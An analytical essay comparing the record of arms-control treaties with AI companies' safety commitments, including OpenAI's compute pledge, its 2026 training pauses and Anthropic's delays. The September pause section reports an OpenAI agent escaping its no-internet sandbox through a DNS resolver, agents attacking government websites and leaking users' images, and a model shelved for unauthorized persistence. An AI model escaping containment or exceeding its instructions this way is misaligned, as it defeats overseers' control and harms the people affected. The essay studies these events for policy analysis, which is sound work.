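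The treaties also allowed for rivals that refused to be bound. Under an escalator clause in the 1930 treaty, a signatory could exceed its limits if a country not bound by them threatened its security by building warships, and the other signatories could then raise theirs in proportion. In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to limit new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan had not accepted the lower one by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and in 1938, after it refused to say what it was building, the three countries raised the weight limit to 45,000 tons.

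The treaty's escalator clauses let the remaining signatories respond without breaking or abandoning it. But they were relying on rumors and guessed too low. Japan's Yamato was about 64,000 tons and had 18-inch guns. Britain had ordered 14-inch guns for its new battleships before it knew Japan's answer, and it kept them to avoid a delay. An escalator clause keeps law-abiding countries from falling too far behind, but it also relaxes the limit.

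### North Korea and Ukraine

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, promising not to build nuclear weapons. A member may withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors asked to see two sites it had not declared, and suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and fuel oil shipments to the country stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had already served 89 days of its notice a decade earlier.

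The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The Council could have ordered sanctions but did not. China opposed putting pressure on North Korea, the United States was about to invade Iraq, and North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. The Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear program in October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test and 45 months after the country left the treaty. Other countries had plenty of time to respond, but punishing North Korea became more dangerous as it came closer to having a bomb, and its neighbors would have suffered most in a war.

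Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union. In the *Budapest Memorandum* (1994), Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to attack it, and not to use economic coercion against it. Ukraine had sent its last warheads to Russia by mid-1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

In the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States also promised to seek immediate help for Ukraine from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia vetoed resolutions against its own actions in March 2014 and February 2022. The promise was weak even without the veto. According to OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*, it covered only aggression, or a threat of it, "in which nuclear weapons are used". After a conventional attack, the parties only had to consult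 one another. Ukraine asked for consultations in March 2014, and Russia did not attend. Britain and the United States imposed sanctions and later sent weapons, which was more than the memorandum required, but they would not fight a nuclear power.

Ukraine could not undo giving up its warheads, while the other countries' promises stretched into the future. It is hard to say how much protection Ukraine gave up, because Moscow controlled the launch codes and keeping the warheads would have been very expensive and lost Ukraine a great deal of Western support. Russia did keep one part of the bargain. It delivered the reactor fuel it owed Ukraine in return for the warheads, in stages as the warheads left.

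### Leaving before a war

The Ottawa convention of 1997 bans antipersonnel mines. Armies want mines most in wartime, so the convention does not let a country leave during a war. A withdrawal normally takes effect six months after a country gives notice, but if the country is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. All five border Russia, which never joined the convention, and none was at war. The last of these withdrawals took effect in February 2026. A country that expects an invasion has to give notice at least six months ahead, so the notice period encourages countries to leave because of a war that may never come. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before its obligations came due for much the same reason.

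Ukraine could not leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, because it was already at war. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention instead, because circumstances had fundamentally changed. Several other members objected that the convention does not allow suspension, but they could only express disapproval, and few governments were eager to punish a country under invasion.

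### Poison gas in the Second World War

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas in war but not its possession. Many countries reserved the right to use gas against anyone who used it first. All the main powers in Europe then stockpiled it, and their armies almost entirely refrained from using it against one another in battle. (This restraint did not protect people who had no army to retaliate for them. Germany murdered millions of Jews and others, many of them with poison gas.)

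Fear of retaliation was probably part of the reason Germany did not use gas against Allied forces in the Second World War. Winston Churchill warned in May 1942 that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it against German cities. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but German officials suspected that the Allies had them too. Germany still held back after the balance of power had shifted heavily against it. By 1944 it was losing and might have seemed to have little left to protect, but Allied bombers could reach almost any German city, so retaliation would have been worse than in 1940.

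Countries that could not retaliate had much less protection from gas attacks. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 although it had ratified the Geneva Protocol. Japan, which had not ratified it, used gas in China.

Gas was also a fairly poor weapon. It drifted with the wind and slowed the army that used it, so breaking the promise not to use it first would have gained little. The promise was also never put to its hardest test, because Germany did not invade Britain. In 1940 the British government had prepared to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches, which would have broken its promise unless Germany had used gas first.

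### Missiles under inspection

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited former bases and kept watch outside one missile factory in each country. The Soviet Union collapsed six months later, but the inspections continued for the full 13 years set by the treaty, ending in 2001.

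The treaty lasted partly because either side could have replaced its missiles if the other had cheated. Its terms also suited both sides. The Soviet Union wanted to be rid of American missiles that could hit it within minutes, and after 1991 Russia could hardly afford new missiles of its own.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty collapsed after Russia regained strength. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials spent almost five years trying to persuade Russia to comply. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice, and the treaty ended that August. Leaving was a weak punishment, because it freed Russia to deploy the missile openly. But the United States also had another reason to leave, because China had never joined and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. Sixteen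 days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile.

### Limits without inspectors

The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them after it invaded Ukraine. In early 2023 the United States found Russia in noncompliance, mainly because of that refusal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. Less than a month later Russia suspended the treaty. An article in Lawfare argues that Russia kept the treaty legally alive so that it could demand changes in American policy toward Ukraine in return for complying. The Biden administration called the suspension legally invalid and announced countermeasures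 in the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), and the United States stopped sharing most of its own data too.

Russia promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits until February 2026 anyway, and the United States said it would do the same. Both appear to have done so for a while. Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance* reported an American finding that, as of July 2023, Russia had not engaged in significant activity above the limits. The United States also warned that its confidence would fade without inspections. That confidence did fade, and the U.S. State Department (2025) could not give details of Russia's totals or certify that Russia was complying at the end of 2024.

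In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The French Foreign Ministry's *Expiry of the New START Treaty* (2026) held Russia responsible because it had suspended its participation. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) blamed American hostility and missile defenses, and declared that neither country was bound any longer. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

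That commitment depends on what the other side does, and without inspections each side knows less and less about whether the other is keeping to it. Liang quotes Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warning that Russia could quickly pull ahead if both countries began loading extra warheads onto their missiles.

China's growing arsenal made a limit that bound only two countries less attractive to the United States. On 19 November 2026, after meeting in Shenzhen, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

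### Why a good record can mislead

Most states keep most of their treaties, usually without any threat of punishment. In the 1990s the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, among others, concluded that enforcement matters little. They attributed most violations to vague terms, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes beyond governments' control. They recommended technical help, greater openness and better ways to settle disputes.

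Downs and colleagues object that states choose which treaties to sign, and mostly choose ones that require little of them. They imagine a school board member who cuts the music budget, so that her district's orchestras lose three-quarters of their rehearsals. She counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds that these orchestras make no more mistakes than orchestras elsewhere. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

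A state can easily keep a treaty that requires little more than it would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires much more than that. In their model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to stop cheating. For cuts of more than about 37%, even the threat of permanent retaliation is not enough, because as the cuts get larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the agreement.

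Much of the Cold War record looks shallow by this standard. A 1972 agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States had none under construction. Its successor, signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. The INF Treaty and the 1991 START treaty required much larger changes. But Downs and colleagues doubt that even these were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system that might otherwise have kept the weapons no longer existed.

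Failures are hard to interpret too. The naval treaties did not prevent a world war, but they saved the signatories more than a decade of spending on large warships. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* looks at a wider range of agreements and finds that arms control is possible even in tense times. It also argues that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. Russia, for example, clearly violated the inspection rules after 2023, but for at least several months it seems to have kept to the warhead limits that the inspections were meant to protect.

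### What inspectors see besides weapons

States rarely agree to give inspectors unrestricted access, though it could help enforce deeper arms agreements. Coe and Vaynman explain that an inspector looking for banned weapons may also learn where a country keeps its other weapons, how good they are, and how to attack them.

In their model, inspections must make detection likely enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. Suppose deterrence requires a 60% chance of catching a violation, but any access that raises the chance above 45% also exposes the host to attack. No level of inspection meets both requirements, so there is no agreement, even though both states would be better off with one. If inspections revealed only violations, the two states in the model could always reach an agreement,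 however tempting it was to cheat, because the host would lose nothing by giving inspectors full access.

After 1991, Iraq could not prove it had disarmed without putting Saddam Hussein at risk. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. To confirm that the programs were over, inspectors had to see Saddam's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons and also guarded him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took Saddam's obstruction of inspectors as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

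In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept them itself. It later suggested a sensor at the exit of a single factory, which would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The sensor could have missed some violations, but both governments thought it was good enough.

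### Which features carry over to AI

| Case | Who could respond | What a response would have cost them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland | France, Britain and Italy | A possible war | Nobody responded |
| Naval treaties | Any signatory, by building ships | Money | Limits mostly held until Japan left |
| North Korea | The Security Council or the United States | A possible war next to Seoul | It left and built a bomb |
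| Budapest Memorandum | Britain and the United States | War with a nuclear power | Russia broke it |
| Landmine convention | Other members | No real penalty available | Five countries left and Ukraine claimed to suspend it |
| Gas in Europe | Whichever side was attacked | Little, once the other side had used gas | Held in battle |
| INF Treaty | Either side, by building missiles | Money and the loss of the limits | Held for about two decades |
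| New START | Either side, by adding warheads | Money and the loss of the limits | Numerical limits outlasted inspections |

Promises lasted longest when the injured party could respond in kind, without a vote and without taking on a much greater danger. Guarantees that depended on another state going to war were the least durable. Some agreements survived a shift in power. The INF inspections continued after the Soviet Union dissolved, and restraint in the use of gas lasted through Germany's defeat. Shifts in power mattered more when they made it riskier to respond to a violation, as in the Rhineland and North Korea.

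An American or Chinese promise to slow AI development would have some advantages. Either country could respond to a breach by speeding up again, without the other's consent or a Security Council vote. But speeding up would end the slowdown, just as invoking the escalator clauses raised the naval limits. Speeding up also takes time. Japan needed about four years to build the Yamato, and North Korea tested a bomb almost four years after leaving its treaty. If AI speeds up its own development, a rival could have far less time to respond.

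AI is also harder to inspect than a shipyard. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma states face when they want to curb a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. Governments failed to limit military aircraft in the 1920s and 1930s partly because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. A large data center is as visible as a battleship, but its work can change as easily as an aircraft factory's, and nobody can see the change from outside. Checking that work may expose trade secrets or the model itself, which is why Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. The INF sensor is a reason to look for devices that detect one narrow fact, such as whether a training run has exceeded an agreed size, and reveal nothing else.

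The history of gas warfare may be a useful precedent for promises that are easy to keep. Governments have strong reasons not to release an AI-designed pathogen that could kill their own citizens, so a ban on such weapons might hold better than a limit on the capabilities both sides want most. By the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, though, keeping the easier promise would be little evidence that governments would keep the harder one.

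The arms-control record is a better guide to agreements between governments than to promises by companies, because a court can enforce a company's promise if a law or contract gives it grounds.

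## Have AI companies kept promises that became costly?

Few of the safety promises AI companies have made are legally enforceable. For the rest, only V, the value of being trusted, offsets G, the gain from breaking the promise, in the formula pL + V ≥ G. The best evidence of how much companies value being trusted is what they do when a promise becomes expensive to keep.

### Scores for the White House promises of 2023

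In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined over the next year. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders attack their models to find flaws, to protect model weights from theft, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated images and audio.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

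A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company had kept its commitment, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reports, and a company has good reason not to publish security details that could help thieves. The method can also score a company too highly, because it leaves out leaks and press reports. A company that published a reassuring account of its practices could earn the point even if a reporter had found otherwise.

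Most of the items also required little of companies. They could earn points by paying people who report security flaws, supporting education about AI, or publishing their models' limitations, and a large developer would probably do much of this anyway. Downs and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions from treaties that require little of the states that sign them, and the same warning applies here. Protecting model weights is probably one of the more demanding items, and it has the lowest scores, but secrecy could also explain those scores. None of the 30 questions covers what a company did when a commitment conflicted with something it badly wanted.

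Some companies have missed even promises that were easy to keep. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, which included publishing a safety framework, and four more joined later. In December 2025, ten months after the original deadline, METR counted only 12 of the 20 with a published framework. California law now requires the largest developers to publish one, so a new framework is weaker evidence that a company keeps voluntary promises.

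In China, 17 companies signed a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024 (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). They promised to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterward. One signatory, DeepSeek, has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks but has not published the results.

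### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give a new team, over four years, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team would study how to control AI much smarter than people. Chips were scarce, and OpenAI could use the same ones to serve ChatGPT's customers or train its next model.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to a fifth, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Both of the team's leaders left that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

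The promise should have become easier to keep over time, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If that computing power tripled every year, the promised amount would equal only about 0.25% of the total by 2027. OpenAI could say in its defense that the four years had not run out. But the pledge had no yearly schedule and nobody outside OpenAI could count the chips, so the company could fall short by refusing one request for computing power after another, and each refusal would look like an ordinary budget decision. The researchers' only way to enforce the promise was to resign and say why.

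### A promise the government wanted broken

In 2025 the US Defense Department signed a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic did not allow customers to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures.

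Anthropic's dispute with the federal government is the clearest case of an AI company keeping to a stated limit at a high financial cost. Anthropic risked its contract with the government, its other federal business, and sales to companies that work for the military. The government, which has more power over AI companies than anyone else, was punishing Anthropic for keeping its promise. Outsiders could easily check what Anthropic did because both sides argued in public.

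The refusal probably also raised V, since many of Anthropic's staff and customers care about such limits. But it is a poor guide to what the company will do about its other promises, because turning down a customer lost Anthropic money without putting it behind its rivals. Pausing development would have put it behind, and Anthropic had dropped its duty to pause three days before Trump's order.

### Holding back Mythos Preview

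In April 2026 Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much greater hacking ability than its earlier ones. It gave the model only to selected organizations, for finding and repairing flaws in their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them.

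Anthropic's scaling policy had thresholds for weapons and automated research but not for hacking, so the company seems to have restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily. It gave up general sales of its best model for about two months. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The public could see that Mythos Preview was not on general sale, but only Anthropic knew how much revenue it had given up.

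That same month the government intervened more directly in a release. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and wanted to approve access customer by customer. Officials can evidently pressure a company without a new law, but whether they do depends on who is in office and what worries them.

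### What OpenAI did when a model became Critical

OpenAI's framework required a halt at the Critical level until the company had specified safeguards, and Astra triggered this requirement in 2026. By 18 August, when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it had already stopped some of its training for two weeks.

In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, 刘 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI's pause covered reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release. Some of the work had resumed by 19 August, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run. Altman still expected to launch new models soon and said the slowdown would affect later ones. OpenAI also introduced monitoring meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that the monitoring would take about 20% as much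 computing power as the work being monitored.

On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra needed stronger safeguards for release, and the model was on the market within ten days. By then customers were using it so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

OpenAI appears to have done what the rule required, since it specified safeguards before the release. But OpenAI wrote those safeguards itself and decided when they were good enough. The rule may have made the company more careful, but the Hugging Face attack was a strong reason to slow down anyway, so the rule's effect is hard to tell. Astra, the first model to reach OpenAI's strictest threshold, also shows how G can rise with the trigger, because it was popular enough to use up the company's spare chips.

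### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The new controls soon failed. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Five days later OpenAI disclosed the escape and said it was pausing the training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). It would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and after further attempts to break the system, and it would judge both conditions itself.

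No detailed promise required this pause. In August, Altman had said only that OpenAI would act if it felt capabilities were moving faster than safety. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure.

Carrying on would have been costly too. OpenAI's agents had by then attacked government websites in the United States and Australia and leaked private images belonging to ChatGPT users. Another escape could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and demands for regulation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company has a selfish reason for restraint when the danger threatens its own profits, as it did for OpenAI. The pause is therefore good evidence that a company will stop when its own models are embarrassing it in public, but weaker evidence that it will stop when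 the danger would fall mainly on other people.

On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorized behavior.

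Persistence made the model both more useful to customers and more dangerous. OpenAI gave up the release, though a model that exceeds its instructions can also drive customers away. The announcement came one day before technology executives met Trump to sign the Accord, when appearing responsible mattered more than usual. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision set back its product line by about a month.

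### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November, in the same essay that set out his principles for legislation, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Anthropic had planned to begin in November and will now wait until at least January. It wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, meaning that the model's aims match what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident caused the delay.

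Anthropic used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

The same essay introduced the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to help build the next one. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the wait is an experiment and applies only to a model that "advances the frontier". The company may lengthen the wait over time.

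*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay that calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would use up half its lead.

The safety benefit may be much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long each measure would delay dangerous AI.

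| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic continued its other research, so it presumably loses little research progress. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low, and all these estimates are medians of very uncertain forecasts. They suggest that the 14-day wait would be more useful than the postponement, as long as Anthropic keeps observing it while AI speeds up its own development. During that period, two weeks will become more and more valuable to Anthropic, and nothing prevents the company from ending the experiment.

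Outsiders will find it hard to check either measure. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one set of models and was moving its chips to later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. In August, some Chinese internet users had raised a similar doubt about OpenAI, suggesting that a company could blame safety for a training run that was going badly. Another reader of the post thought a whistleblower would expose a fake pause. METR's staff inside Anthropic may be able to tell what the company is doing, but Anthropic can still remove the details from what they publish.

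Anthropic also has new shareholders to satisfy, having listed on Nasdaq earlier in November at $83 a share. The shares fell below that price in the week before the announcement, but on the morning of 30 November they were up about 8%, at $98.85. Investors therefore did not treat the delay as a disaster, though a share price can move for many reasons in one morning.

A stock-market listing lets shareholders sue a company that misleads investors about something important. That gives Anthropic a reason not to claim a pause it hasn't made, but it doesn't oblige the company to continue a real one. The Straits Times attributed the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 Amodei recommended partly to investors, who want new models that keep the company competitive.

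### Two readings of the record

| Case | Did an earlier promise require it? | What it cost | Who could enforce it | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing pledge | Yes, but OpenAI reportedly fell far short | Scarce chips | Nobody | Only through leaks and departing staff |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Yes, its own terms of use | Federal business | Nobody, and the government opposed the limits | Yes |
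| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | No | About two months of wider sales | Nobody | Yes |
| OpenAI's safeguards for Astra | Yes, its framework | Monitoring and some delay | A committee of OpenAI's board | Partly |
| OpenAI's September pause | Only a vague statement | Lost training time | Nobody outside OpenAI | Hardly |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cited its own standards | About a month | A committee of OpenAI's board | The delay, but not the reason |
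| Anthropic's postponed training | No | At least six weeks | Nobody | Hardly |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | Two weeks per model | Nobody | Hardly |

A hopeful reader can point out that both companies gave something up during a fierce race, though no law required it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, with "real commercial consequences". Restraint has not ruined the company, which took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion. If customers and recruits reward caution, V may be large enough to support some costly promises.

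A skeptic would answer that most of these acts were not promises. The companies chose when to stop, for how long, and what would count as ready, and they can choose the opposite next time without breaking their word. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced by circumstances.

The skeptic has the stronger case on the promises themselves. In three cases, an earlier promise clearly required something. OpenAI reportedly fell far short of one promise and set the terms of its own compliance with another. Anthropic kept the third, its limits on military use, but doing so did not require it to fall behind a rival. The hopeful reader is right that companies will accept some losses for safety. But the delays of 2026 lasted weeks or a couple of months, and even the six months for which Anthropic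 held back its first Claude model fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei now hopes for. Companies that accept short delays may not be willing to accept a delay of a year.

The record is also more convincing on promises not to release a model than on promises not to train one, because hardly anyone outside a company can see what its chips are training. The promises about training matter more, since a company could gain most of its advantage from models it has never sold as AI takes over more research.

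Anthropic and OpenAI both now say they would make a much greater sacrifice if they had to. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than do it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its future. Both commitments are enormous, and each takes effect only if the company that would have to stop decides that its condition has been met.

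OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared limits, partly so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going past each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin notes that the essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

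If Anthropic reaches January with its security or alignment below the standard it set, and a rival has just released a better model, extending the delay will be harder than announcing it was. An extension under those conditions would be better evidence that Anthropic keeps difficult promises than anything it did in November.

### No bankruptcy yet

As of early December 2026, no large frontier developer had become insolvent, so nobody knows whether a failing one would keep its safety promises. The closest case is Inflection, which signed the White House commitments in July 2023. In March 2024, Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff. The remaining company signed the Seoul commitments two months later, but it was not among the 12 companies that METR found had published a framework.

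The largest developers have been able to raise money despite large losses. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $12.3 billion in the second, almost twice its revenue, and some shareholders were disappointed that it was not catching up with Anthropic. A company that could no longer cover such losses would have to spend less on chips. Monitoring that uses a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors would be an obvious thing to cut first, because customers would not notice.
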